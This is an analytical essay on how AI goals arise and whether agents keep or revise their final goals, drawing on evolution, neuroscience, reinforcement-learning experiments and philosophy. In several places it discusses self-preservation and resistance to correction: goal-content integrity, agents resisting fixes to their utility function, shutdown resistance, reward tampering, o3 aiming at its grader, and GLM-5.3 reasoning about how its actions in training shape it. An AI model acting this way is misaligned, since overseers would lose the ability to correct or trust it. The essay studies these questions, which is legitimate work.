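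It is hard to say how much of a person's motives a model adopts when it learns to write like that person. A model can continue a jealous husband's letter without being jealous, just as a novelist can. But if training rewards replies in which the model plays a patient and helpful assistant, it strengthens the features that produce patience and helpfulness in that character, and these may guide what the model does as an agent. The features come from people who wrote for their own reasons, not from the reward function or a decision by the designers. Those people got their motives from evolution, upbringing and one another.

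## What human motivation shows about where goals come from

Language models learn from text written by people whose motives no designer chose. Writers on AI have therefore looked to humans for evidence about what goals machines could develop. They use three arguments, based on how human motives arose, how untidy those motives are, and how people acquire new goals during their lives. People often conflate these arguments, but each supports a different conclusion.

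### What natural selection favoured

The argument from origin compares training with evolution:

1. Natural selection shaped the human brain by favouring genes that left more copies of themselves.
2. People want many things other than copies of their genes, and often knowingly act in ways that produce fewer.
3. So what a process selects for need not be what its products want.
4. Training also selects, so a trained machine may want something other than what its training rewarded.

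Evolution optimised people for reproduction, yet people use condoms. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* describes this as the main argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks parents whether they care that their children have genomes, and whether almost everything of value would be gone if the children could move to silicon. It also imagines an offer to kill you now and replace you with something that spreads your genes as efficiently as possible. Anyone whose final goal was genetic fitness would accept at once.

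Step 3 is only the claim that the two can differ, so one example is enough to establish it. Step 4 depends on training resembling natural selection in relevant ways, and critics have found several differences.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a designer, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nature defines no reward function for living things. People who use condoms are therefore not defying anyone's intention, or even a specified objective. But the argument from evolution requires neither. It requires only selection, and genes that led to more descendants did spread, whatever their carriers wanted.

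*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* objects that selection doesn't target fitness, which only measures how strongly selection acts on particular traits, such as thick fur. The favoured traits change with the surroundings, whereas someone who trains a program to classify pictures rewards the same property throughout, so the program should be much more likely to end up doing what it was selected for. A reply to the post accepts most of the biology but argues that natural selection is still a reasonable analogy. A constant standard probably helps but doesn't guarantee the intended result. The reward in CoinRun never changed during training, and the agent still learned to run to the right.

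Another difference is that natural selection can't correct anyone's behaviour from day to day. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes how the animals of one generation collectively go through billions of steps of learning, then die, and what they learned is lost. Selection only shifts the balance of inherited traits a little. A person who makes 100 decisions a day for 70 years makes about 2.5 million, and gets no feedback from selection on any of them. But developers can score a model's answers one by one and adjust the model as they go. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution* similarly points out that evolution could influence a person's later behaviour only through circuitry that was in place beforehand.

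Natural selection also couldn't have aimed people's motives directly at genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until recently. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, contrasts this with language models, which learn early on what people mean by honesty and helpfulness. Training can then strengthen motives that use those concepts, but it can also strengthen motives that use the concept of a grader, as happened with OpenAI's o3.

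These differences have led some writers to look for a closer parallel. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* suggests comparing training with animal breeding, where someone chooses the parents with a purpose in mind. Sheepdog breeders wanted dogs that would herd sheep and got them, but some of these dogs also try to herd children.

*Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* compares AI training with what a person learns in one lifetime under the influence of the brain's reward system, rather than with evolution. Quintin Pope defended this comparison on the podcast AXRP (2023) as part of shard theory, which concerns what AI training and human learning have in common. On this view, a signal in the brain corresponds to the reward in training, and an adult's values correspond to the learned goal. An adult's values still differ from the reward signal. For example, a father whose brain has rewarded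 him for time with his daughter will usually want her to do well after his death, when he can no longer receive any reward.

So the argument from origin still holds when the analogy changes, but it shows only that a machine's goals could differ from what its training rewarded, not how likely this is or what the goals would be. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* maintains that evidence from AI systems themselves, even if it is poor, is now much better than the analogy. That seems right, since CoinRun shows the same possibility directly in an artificial system.

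### Many motives and no obvious master

The argument from structure ignores where human motives came from and looks at how they fit together:

1. People are intelligent.
2. Their motives are numerous, conflict with one another, depend on the situation and are partly hidden from the people who have them.
3. So intelligence does not require one fixed final goal.

This is awkward for what Häggström calls the Omohundro-Bostrom theory, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that agents with very different final goals will adopt many of the same instrumental ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) looked for weaknesses in four places, including "the messy case of human motivations". He concluded that the criticisms are a reason for caution about the theory's predictions but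 are "far from conclusive". He also thought there was no other framework for making such predictions.

Häggström's discussion of the paper on the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions covered incoherent goals and problems with the distinction between final and instrumental goals. That distinction is hard to apply to people. Someone may take up running to lose weight, continue out of habit, and ten years later feel lost without it. It isn't obvious whether or when running became a final goal.

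*AI prediction case study 5* tests a claim by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro against human behaviour. He argued that even a machine built only to play chess would tend to improve itself, turn its goal into a utility function and protect that function from change. If machines can have any motive that a person can, people should show the same tendencies, but many seldom try to become more rational, and some turn down high-powered careers. A reader replied that people have short working lives and learning takes them a lot of effort, so these may be sensible human choices that a machine would have no reason to copy.

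Omohundro's claim relies partly on the idea that inconsistent agents lose out. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a pound for each improvement. Starting with A, they pay to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with A again but three pounds poorer. *AI prediction case study 5* answers that people occasionally buy a pointless extended warranty but don't usually lose money like this repeatedly. The pressure to become perfectly consistent is therefore weak. An agent might even resist it, for fear of losing something it valued but had left out of its new utility function. Carlsmith also thinks the pressure is weak, and suggests that someone who wants to get ahead would gain more from going to the gym or taking a public speaking class than from becoming more consistent.

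Human motivation could still have a single goal if some complicated formula combined hunger, thirst, ambition and the rest into one number. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) accept that having several drives doesn't rule this out. They object that a bodily drive often works as a limit to stay within rather than a quantity to maximise, since too much heat or too little water is fatal.

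Suppose an animal has to keep its average risk of being eaten to 1% a day. Foraging brings 10 units of food at a risk of 2%, hiding brings no food and no risk, and each day is independent of the last. The animal's best policy is to forage on half the days, chosen at random, which brings an average of 5 units at a risk of 1%. An agent that maximised the expected value of a single score would forage every day or hide every day, whichever scored higher. It would mix them only if they scored the same, and then it would have no reason to prefer half to any other share.

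In his 2021 reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström suggested that people's flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion rather than a strength. In his account, people search for the meaning of life because they can't see what their final goals are, if they have any. They try one goal after another until something suits them well enough, and meanwhile other people can easily influence them. A paperclip maximiser would have a clear final goal. The closest human equivalent Häggström could think of was a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for his next dose of heroin.

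"Confusion" is a fair word for the state of someone who has a final goal and can't identify it. If people have no such goal at first, they aren't confused about it, and trying out different ways of life may be how they form one. Häggström leaves open which of these is true. The argument from structure holds in either case, because people are intelligent with the motives they have. But he gives good reason not to assume that a more intelligent machine would be as open to new goals as a thoughtful person is.

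### Wanting without liking

Addicts often lack a clear view of what they want. Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that repeated drug use can make part of a vulnerable person's brain react more strongly to anything associated with the drug. The change can last for years. It makes the person want the drug more without liking it more, often despite a sincere wish to stop.

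The first evidence for this split came from rats. Researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the relevant brain regions. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet they showed the same signs of pleasure as before, such as licking their lips, when the researchers put a sweet liquid into their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats became keener to get food without appearing to like it any more. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that these results surprised the researchers, who had assumed that wanting and liking necessarily went together. People with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, also give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they have become apathetic about such things.

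In one study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an injection. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said both were worthless and often insisted that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Not everyone accepts that wanting and liking are so separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory, in which a single specification of a reward, by genes or learning, explains both why an animal works for the reward and what it feels on getting it. The theory treats dopamine-dependent wanting as a learned attraction to things associated with reward, which is only part of motivation. The dispute is mostly about how the brain divides these functions, and both sides agree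 that this attraction contributes to addiction.

The cocaine users had a preference that they honestly denied. An agent's choices, enjoyment and reports about itself can evidently all differ. A machine might therefore steer strongly towards something without enjoying anything, and it might answer honestly but wrongly when asked about its goals.

### Goals that nobody is born with

The argument from acquired goals is closest to the claim that a machine can want only what its makers gave it:

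1. Nobody is born wanting a doctorate.
2. Some adults want one, and some of them want it for its own sake.
3. So a mind can acquire final goals that it didn't start with.

Children at play invent goals all the time. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, tested 38 four- and five-year-olds in two rooms at a children's museum. One room had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils on the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them. The other had a box of stickers on the carpet, at the centre of a spiral path of coloured dots. In one room, the experimenter said she needed a pencil or some stickers, and the child got them as a favour. In the other, she told the child to go and play, perhaps at a game of getting the pencil or the box.

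| Task | Took the harder way when asked to help | Took the harder way when told to play |
|---|---|---|
| Pencils | 7 of 19 (37%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Stickers | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Both tasks | 7 of 38 (18%) | 25 of 38 (66%) |

The difference is clear for the stickers and for the two tasks combined. For the pencils alone it could be due to chance, since more than a third of the helpers also went for the wall, perhaps because pencils on a wall are interesting.

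The children who made things harder for themselves still behaved systematically. All 13 who played at getting a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who avoided the direct route to the stickers kept to the spiral. One child went round five times, and at one point put the stickers back in the box to do another lap. Chu and Schulz conclude that children at play take on unnecessary effort and then act efficiently within the harder task.

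The experimenters had put up the pencils, laid out the path and told the children to play, so the setup influenced these goals. The goals also lasted only a few minutes, but adults can pursue equally arbitrary ones for much longer. Gershman's examples from the *Guinness Book of World Records* include Terry Burrows, who cleaned three office windows in 9.14 seconds, and Bruce Masters, who visited 46,495 pubs.

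A sceptic will answer that all these pursuits serve needs that people are born with. Some of the needs are bodily. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* defines a reward as roughly how far an outcome brings the body back towards its proper balance. If $D$ is the distance between the body's state and its ideal state, a simple version is

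$$\text{reward} = D(\text{before}) - D(\text{after})$$

Suppose a person's ideal body temperature is 37°C, and their reward is the number of degrees by which they get closer to it. A hot bath that warms them from 35°C to 36°C gives a reward of 1. If the same bath warms them from 37°C to 38°C, the reward is −1. People can therefore seek opposite things at different times while the rule that determines their rewards stays the same.

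*Creating Complex Goals* (2025) suggests how needs as simple as maintaining body temperature could lead to goals as complex as earning a doctorate. A baby needs to be close to a parent and also needs to explore, but it can't explore while being held and misses the parent when it is put down. Then it discovers that a smile from across the room is nearly as good as being held, so it can meet both needs at once. Getting smiles becomes a goal in its own right, and the same process later leads the child to seek spoken approval, good marks and acceptance by society. This is a model rather than an experimental result, but it is a plausible account of how a few simple needs could grow into goals that differ from person to person.

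Even if the account is correct, a doctorate may be more than a means to approval, because a goal's origin doesn't determine its present role. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* gives the example of going to a fancy restaurant, a goal related to hunger that can lead someone to look for restaurants when they aren't hungry. *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* also distinguishes between the value people calculate from a goal's expected consequences and the value they simply feel it has. The doctorate is an instrumental goal for a student who would drop it on finding an easier way to impress people, but it appears to be a final goal for one who would finish it even if nobody ever found out.

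### A reward that differs from its purpose

Curiosity is harder to explain as a means to food or warmth, since people and animals explore even when exploring has never brought them either. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto suggest that evolution probably made play and exploration enjoyable because they had helped earlier generations reproduce. Curiosity would then be a built-in reward, as basic as the taste of food, though a child would still have to learn which things satisfy it.

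To show how such a reward could arise, Singh and colleagues separate the measure by which a designer or evolution judges an agent, which they call fitness, from the reward that the agent itself learns from. The best reward is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\,[F(h_r)]$$

Here $h_r$ is the whole history of an agent that learns from the reward $r$, $F$ is the fitness of that history, and "arg max" means the $r$ that gives the highest result. Experiments with simulated agents on a grid of 36 squares tested the seemingly obvious idea that the best reward is fitness itself.

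In the first experiment, the grid had food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained a point of fitness for every step it wasn't hungry, and none for drinking. But a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after drinking, it became thirsty again in about ten steps on average. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
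|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent spent nearly all its time hungry, so the first two rows matter most. Under the best reward function, a hungry agent received 0.04 more reward when it wasn't thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Many reward functions beat the best one that depended on fitness alone, and all of them penalised thirst. When the penalty was too large, agents spent so much time getting water that they ate too little.

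The second experiment produced something like curiosity. The grid had two boxes, and in one version they held no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best of some 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent slightly more reward when a box was half open. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while this did nothing for its fitness, and it could take advantage as soon as food appeared. Agents that learned only from fitness had to start learning from scratch at that point.

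The agents benefit from these extra rewards because they are limited. An agent that could work out all the consequences of drinking would need no separate reward for it. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues use the term "optimal reward problem" for choosing which reward to build into an agent, and describe earlier results in which a well-chosen reward partly makes up for limited computing power. In their experiments, Singh and colleagues still defined fitness and searched for the best reward themselves. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) replaces this central search with simulated agents that inherit their reward functions from a parent and reproduce or die according to their age and energy.

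These results partly support the sceptic, because they show that an agent can pursue something that looks pointless, such as opening empty boxes, entirely because of a built-in reward. So acquired goals don't prove that a mind has gone beyond the reward it was given. But the results also count against the idea that an agent which keeps to its given reward must want what its designer wants. The designer cared about how much the agent ate, and the agent ate most when it was built to care about boxes too. If the food had never arrived, the agent might have kept opening boxes all its life, with no benefit by the designer's measure.

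### Strange motives and safe ones

A machine's preferences could therefore go beyond its specified objective, as the box-opener's go beyond eating, and still not be human-like, wise or kind. Human goals developed through having a body, growing up and living with other people, and a machine may have done none of these. Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AI systems will have strange motives, and asks how much that matters for safety.

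Yudkowsky and Soares argue, in Carlsmith's summary, that current methods will produce machines with a tangle of alien drives that happened to produce high scores in training. Such a machine would most want a world that people would find worthless, and a superintelligence could create it.

Carlsmith questions the first step because models seem to pick up many human concepts from text. When current models deceive people or resist being shut down, they mostly seem to do it for reasons people can recognise, such as being helpful or finishing a task. He adds that people who treat every case of odd behaviour as evidence of alien motives should also count the many times models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

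Carlsmith's main reply is that strange motives need not be dangerous. He accepts that it would be disastrous to let a machine reshape the whole future according to values that were even slightly wrong. But he wants developers to build machines that follow instructions safely, and for this the important motives concern actions rather than distant outcomes. A person who refuses to lie will refuse today even if this means telling five lies next week, because they aren't trying to minimise the total number of lies. A machine could similarly refuse to seize power, whatever it might achieve by doing so. Carlsmith compares machines with strange motives to image recognition programs, which recognise cats differently from us and can be fooled by doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person, yet can be reliable enough to use.

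A machine with some desire for power might also not seek it if it was averse enough to the necessary steps or to the risk of failure. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares neglect this by assuming that taking over would have almost no downside for the machine. This is a reasonable point, though it is weaker for machines that people can't restrain.

Human-like motives would not guarantee safety. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed. A machine with similar motives might resist being switched off or retrained, and its developers need to be able to do both.

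Strange drives do make a machine harder to predict. Warehouse staff can guess what a new colleague will do in a fire because they know roughly what people care about, but they couldn't make the same guess about the lamp-seeking robot unless they knew about the lamps. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to restrain machines more intelligent than people.

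## Whether an agent could rationally change its final goals

Developers who find that a machine has the wrong drives will want to replace them. The machine might resist, or it might come to reject those drives and replace them itself. Which response is rational depends on the standard the machine uses to judge a change of goal.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

Suppose a machine's final goal is to make paperclips, and it considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It predicts that there will be 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 5 if it switches. It judges both options by its current goal, so it chooses not to switch. The ecosystems it would save don't affect the decision, because preserving them isn't yet its goal.

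Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions. Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists attempts to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

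Bostrom calls an agent's preservation of its final goals "goal-content integrity" and thinks that, for software, it is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to avoid deletion if a copy with the same goal keeps running. But it would have a reason to stop someone from changing its goal, even if the change left it running.

### When the old goal favours a new one

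The same reasoning can also lead a machine to change its final goal. Häggström imagines that a far more powerful machine, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. Obeying yields more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. Even with a one in a million chance that the captor keeps the promise, obeying yields $10^{11}$ paperclips on average.

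Häggström adds that a machine might refuse to change its final goal if it followed functional decision theory, a newer and disputed account of rational choice. The theory's supporters developed it partly to protect agents from blackmail. If a captor can read the machine's code and see that threats never work on it, the captor has nothing to gain by threatening it.

Less dramatic bargains could have the same effect. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to adopt the promotion of a company's products as one of its goals, and that a defeated military system would rather keep only some of its original goals than be destroyed. Bostrom points out that an agent may lose good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word. Suppose the paperclip maximiser expects to make 100 paperclips, and could make 50 more through a trade, but only if it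 adopted promise-keeping as a second final goal and let its partner check. If keeping its promises later means making 10 fewer paperclips, it still ends up with 140, so it should make the change.

An agent might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might delete part of a complicated utility function because storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

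Bostrom gives the human example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. This person may already value becoming someone who cares about another person in that way, or they may want the experience of being a parent, which includes the change in values. In either case, their present values give them a reason to acquire the new one.

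In all these cases the old goal makes the decision. None of them involves an agent concluding that its old goal was a mistake.

### Which utility function judges the future

The comparison of 100 with 5 assumes that the machine judges the future by its present goal and foresees how a new goal would change its behaviour. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out what happens when an agent fails to do one or both of these.

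In one thought experiment, a generally intelligent program plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility function is that reward. A bug in the interface lets the program type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score of 1.

A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. A "realistic" agent judges the whole future by the utility function it has now. If $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, $u_1$ is the present utility function and $u_{k+1}$ is the one the agent has just after step $k$, the two agents maximise

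$$\text{hedonistic: } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} u_{k+1}(h_k)\right] \qquad \text{realistic: } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} u_1(h_k)\right]$$

An "ignorant" agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts the future as if changing itself would not affect what it does later.

Suppose the program averages 0.6 per move when it plays to win and would average 0.1 if winning were no longer its goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, averaging 0.6 forever is worth 6 in total, and averaging 0.1 is worth 1.

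| Agent | Value it expects if it keeps its utility function | Value it expects if it types the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps playing chess |

The hedonistic agent expects that changing its function will give it the top score forever, whatever happens on the board. After the change, it may care only about preventing anyone from restoring the old function, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no wish to change its function but sees no harm in doing so, so it may ruin itself by accident.

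Only the realistic agent preserves its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions according to its original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. They call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function, since that is exactly what it maximises. Their results for the other two agents are more informative, because they show that being good at maximising isn't enough to preserve a goal.

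The proof assumes that the agent knows what every change to itself would do. It also covers only changes to the agent, so the realistic chess program might still tamper with the chessboard software to get full reward for lost games. Designers don't always want an agent to preserve its goals, because if they gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist when they try to correct it.

Everitt and colleagues mention a similar problem with machines meant to learn what to value. If learning simply replaces the machine's utility function with a new one, a realistic agent will want to turn the learning off. A machine would need some present reason to go on learning its final goal.

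### Learning a goal too complex to write down

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence would have to learn its final goal, because nobody could write down a complex goal in full. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is only 20 nanometres long or would snap when used. Most importantly, it leaves open whether an object counts if it can never clip any paper because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more such objects.

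Petersen describes a proposal, which Bostrom favours, for a machine that is unsure which utility function is the right one. It gives each candidate a probability and uses the weighted average. Suppose it can make either 1,000 usable paperclips or 10,000 permanently unusable ones. If it gives a 40% probability to the function that also counts unusable paperclips, the larger batch scores 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000 and the smaller scores 1,000, so it makes the larger batch. If it later lowers that probability to 5%, the larger batch scores only 500, so it makes the usable paperclips.

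This machine has a reason to keep learning, because learning which reading is right helps it by its existing standard. However, someone still has to supply the test for which utility function is right, and Petersen admits that how to do this is a mystery.

He also sees a difficulty with the idea of learning a final goal, which he calls Hume's dilemma. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to come from some further standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Yet people seem to learn what they really want. When Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, readers think he has changed deeply and for the better. One could reply that Scrooge always wanted happiness, but happiness is such a vague goal that working out what it consists of looks much like choosing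 a goal.

Petersen argues that an agent can fill in a vague goal by looking for coherence, the best overall fit between its goals and its beliefs. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids tiny paperclips has to change, and so does a goal of making them from a material that doesn't exist. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself, so learning a final goal is a form of reasoning about it.

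That seems a fair description of how people settle on a career or decide what sort of friend to be. But seeking coherence can lead agents with different starting points to very different goals. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to cause as much suffering as possible. If coherence is too formal to count as a goal, it may also be too formal to give this Caligula any reason to stop.

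### From coherence to other people's goals

Petersen's argument from coherence to ethics starts with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street described the life of such a person, whom she calls Hortense. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she looks like someone who changes her final goals twice a week. To avoid this kind of conflict, an agent has to plan on cooperating with its later selves.

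For software, there may be no clear difference between a later self, a copy and a descendant. They are connected by a shared goal that each passes on to the next. Petersen argues that a machine which understood this would also see that its designers had aimed it at their goals, just as it aims its successors at its own. A machine built to make paperclips would then work out why its designers wanted them and make useful ones. Its designers also inherited goals from other people, so the machine would eventually look for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks plausibly amounts to ethical reasoning.

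Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from the machine's goal back to its designers' wishes. A daughter can know exactly what career her parents planned for her and choose another. Her parents' wishes are important evidence if she is trying to work out what they wanted, but much less so if she already knows what she wants. Petersen's machine would defer to its designers only if its unfinished goal already referred to them in some way, and engineers would have to make sure that it did.

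Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He admits that the argument may not apply to a goal simple enough to program directly, such as making objects of a certain alloy, shape and size.

### When an agent's understanding changes

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that Petersen needn't make that exception, because even precise technical terms depend on theories. Scientists define the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in a certain fraction of a second, so a machine has to understand light, vacuums and seconds to know what a metre is. If it later finds that the theories behind these concepts are confused, it will have to reinterpret any goal that depends on them, or give the goal up as meaningless.

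Totschnig compares this to receiving an old instruction about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Someone who took it literally would have to conclude that it was impossible to carry out. They could instead ask what its authors would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry, but the answer might be very different from what those authors intended.

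Goal preservation gives little guidance in such a case. The paperclip maximiser could compare 100 with 5 because it knew what it was counting. If its goal were to produce phlogiston, both options would score 0 on a literal reading, and it couldn't use that goal to work out which replacement was closest. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might translate its old goal into a new picture of the world, but several translations may be equally faithful.

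Some of this is compatible with goal preservation, because an agent can reinterpret a goal while trying to stay true to it. Totschnig answers that the difference between reinterpreting a goal and changing it hardly matters in practice, since nobody can predict how a superhuman machine will come to understand the words in its goal. He may be exaggerating how far most goals would shift. A modern baker would still understand a Roman's order for a loaf of bread, even though our understanding of matter has changed enormously since Roman times.

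Totschnig's other, more ambitious argument is that a general intelligence would understand what goals are, including that a goal has authority only because it serves some value. It would therefore adopt a goal that people gave it only if the goal seemed valid in light of values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about where values come from, and the main candidates are the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will. Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever is right.

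Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but a follower of Hume would answer that a final goal needn't serve any further value. A machine could understand that people ask for reasons behind their goals and still not require one for its own. If a machine did treat its goals as open to justification, it might well revise them, but Totschnig doesn't show that every general intelligence must treat its goals this way.

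He infers from his conclusion that people needn't fear a paperclip maximiser, but also can't hope for a superhuman AI that stays under their control. He thinks his opponents go wrong by modelling future AI on today's limited machines. In a blog post about the article, Segerdahl (2022) worried instead that philosophers take it as obvious that they should find the right human self-image to project onto future AI, when they should ask whether that aim makes sense.

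### Goals and values in actual programs

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's article, Dennis (2020) looks at the question as a computer scientist. Like Totschnig, she rejects the claim that a rational agent will never do anything that changes its goal, but her reasons are more practical.

One of her reasons is that no machine can predict the world perfectly, since a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. A machine might therefore avoid every action that it expected to change its utility function and still change it by mistake. This is a good reason not to assume that goals will stay fixed, but it doesn't show that changing them would be rational, because the machine would have considered the change a mistake if it had foreseen it.

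Dennis also doubts that real machines will simply maximise. A machine that is short of time may take the first plan that is good enough. Suppose it accepts any plan that yields at least 90 paperclips, and the first one it finds yields 95 but leaves it with a different goal. It takes that plan, even though keeping its goal would have yielded 100. Other programs avoid risky plans even when they score higher on average, or put a logical rule ahead of any score. Dennis writes that for such machines the argument for keeping the same goal "begins to collapse".

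In some branches of AI, a goal is a state of affairs that either holds or doesn't, rather than a quantity to maximise. A machine might therefore aim to make enough paperclips and then move on to something else. Such programs can have several final goals, and researchers have studied how they should choose among them. But there is no generally accepted way for them to add new goals.

Dennis then asks what Totschnig's values could be in a program. One possibility is a higher-level utility function that selects lower-level ones. A machine that served humanity might adopt paperclip-making as a goal, decide that the world had enough paperclips, and start making something else. Totschnig would presumably object that the machine's real final goal was serving humanity, and that this goal never changed. Dennis thinks many people would still call such a machine fully autonomous.

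Other programs represent values as rules. In one design, an "ethical governor" can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target if attacking it would break the laws of war. In another, the ethical part of the program can also make the planning part consider new options. Both designs use values to limit how a machine pursues its goals, not to choose new ones, although Dennis sees no reason in principle why values couldn't do that too. If people can supply the values, a machine might be able to change its goals safely. That would undercut Totschnig's bad news, but only if people could specify the values accurately and keep them from changing too.

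### Whether goal preservation is true by definition

Häggström told Lindenfors that if a paperclip maximiser switched to a worthier goal, paperclips had never really been its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by a deeper standard, and then to pursue that instead. This is the side of Petersen's dilemma in which the deeper standard turns out to be the real final goal.

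The trouble with this reply is that nothing a machine did could count against the claim that rational agents keep their final goals. Suppose two machines have made nothing but paperclips for twenty years, one with the simple goal and one with the longer goal that Häggström describes. Somebody then shows both an excellent argument for preserving ecosystems. On this reply, if a machine switches to preserving ecosystems, it had the longer goal, and if it doesn't, it had the simple one.

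Understood this way, goal preservation is true by definition, apart from special cases such as the ultimatum. It doesn't help predict whether a machine that makes paperclips today will still make them next year.

The claim becomes informative when there is a way to identify the goal beforehand. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the goal is a utility function written into the program, and two of the three agents may abandon it. Häggström could reasonably say that the hedonistic agent's real goal was always to score highly by whatever function it had. But engineers who had read only the utility function would have expected the agent to keep playing chess. To predict its behaviour, they would also have needed to know how it judged the future. They would have even less information about a trained network, since nobody writes down its learned goal.

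The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Totschnig and denies that a fixed reward could govern a general intelligence. In a 2012 essay on AI, he argued that the ability to create new explanations and criticise them distinguishes such a mind, and that it can criticise its own values too. He thought it hopeless to picture those values as habits that rewards strengthen and punishments weaken, although that picture suits most other programs.

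Häggström could ask what standard such a mind uses to criticise its values, and then call that standard its final goal. But on Deutsch's view the mind could criticise that standard too, and then the next one. No single standard would have to stay fixed as its final goal, just as no single belief has to stay fixed while scientists revise their theories. This view is a coherent alternative to Häggström's, and it may better describe thoughtful people, whose motives are mixed. It is less clear why every general intelligence must work this way. Armstrong's combination of an oracle and a simple agent whose goal is to make paperclips could use every new explanation the oracle produced without questioning that goal.

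Deutsch's objection also applies more to a mind governed by reward than to one shaped by it. If Turner is right that training doesn't necessarily make a network seek reward, developers could use rewards to train a system that later criticised its own values.

### Models that reason about their training

Current language models usually can't edit their own weights, but their behavior in training affects how training changes them. A model that understood this could try to protect its goals by behaving in ways that wouldn't lead to their removal.

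Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons along these lines. They found this reasoning while reading transcripts of standard behavioural tests at Apollo Research and hadn't tried to produce it. The tests where it appeared didn't mention training or future models. The model sometimes reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely later. When deciding what to do, it also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations.

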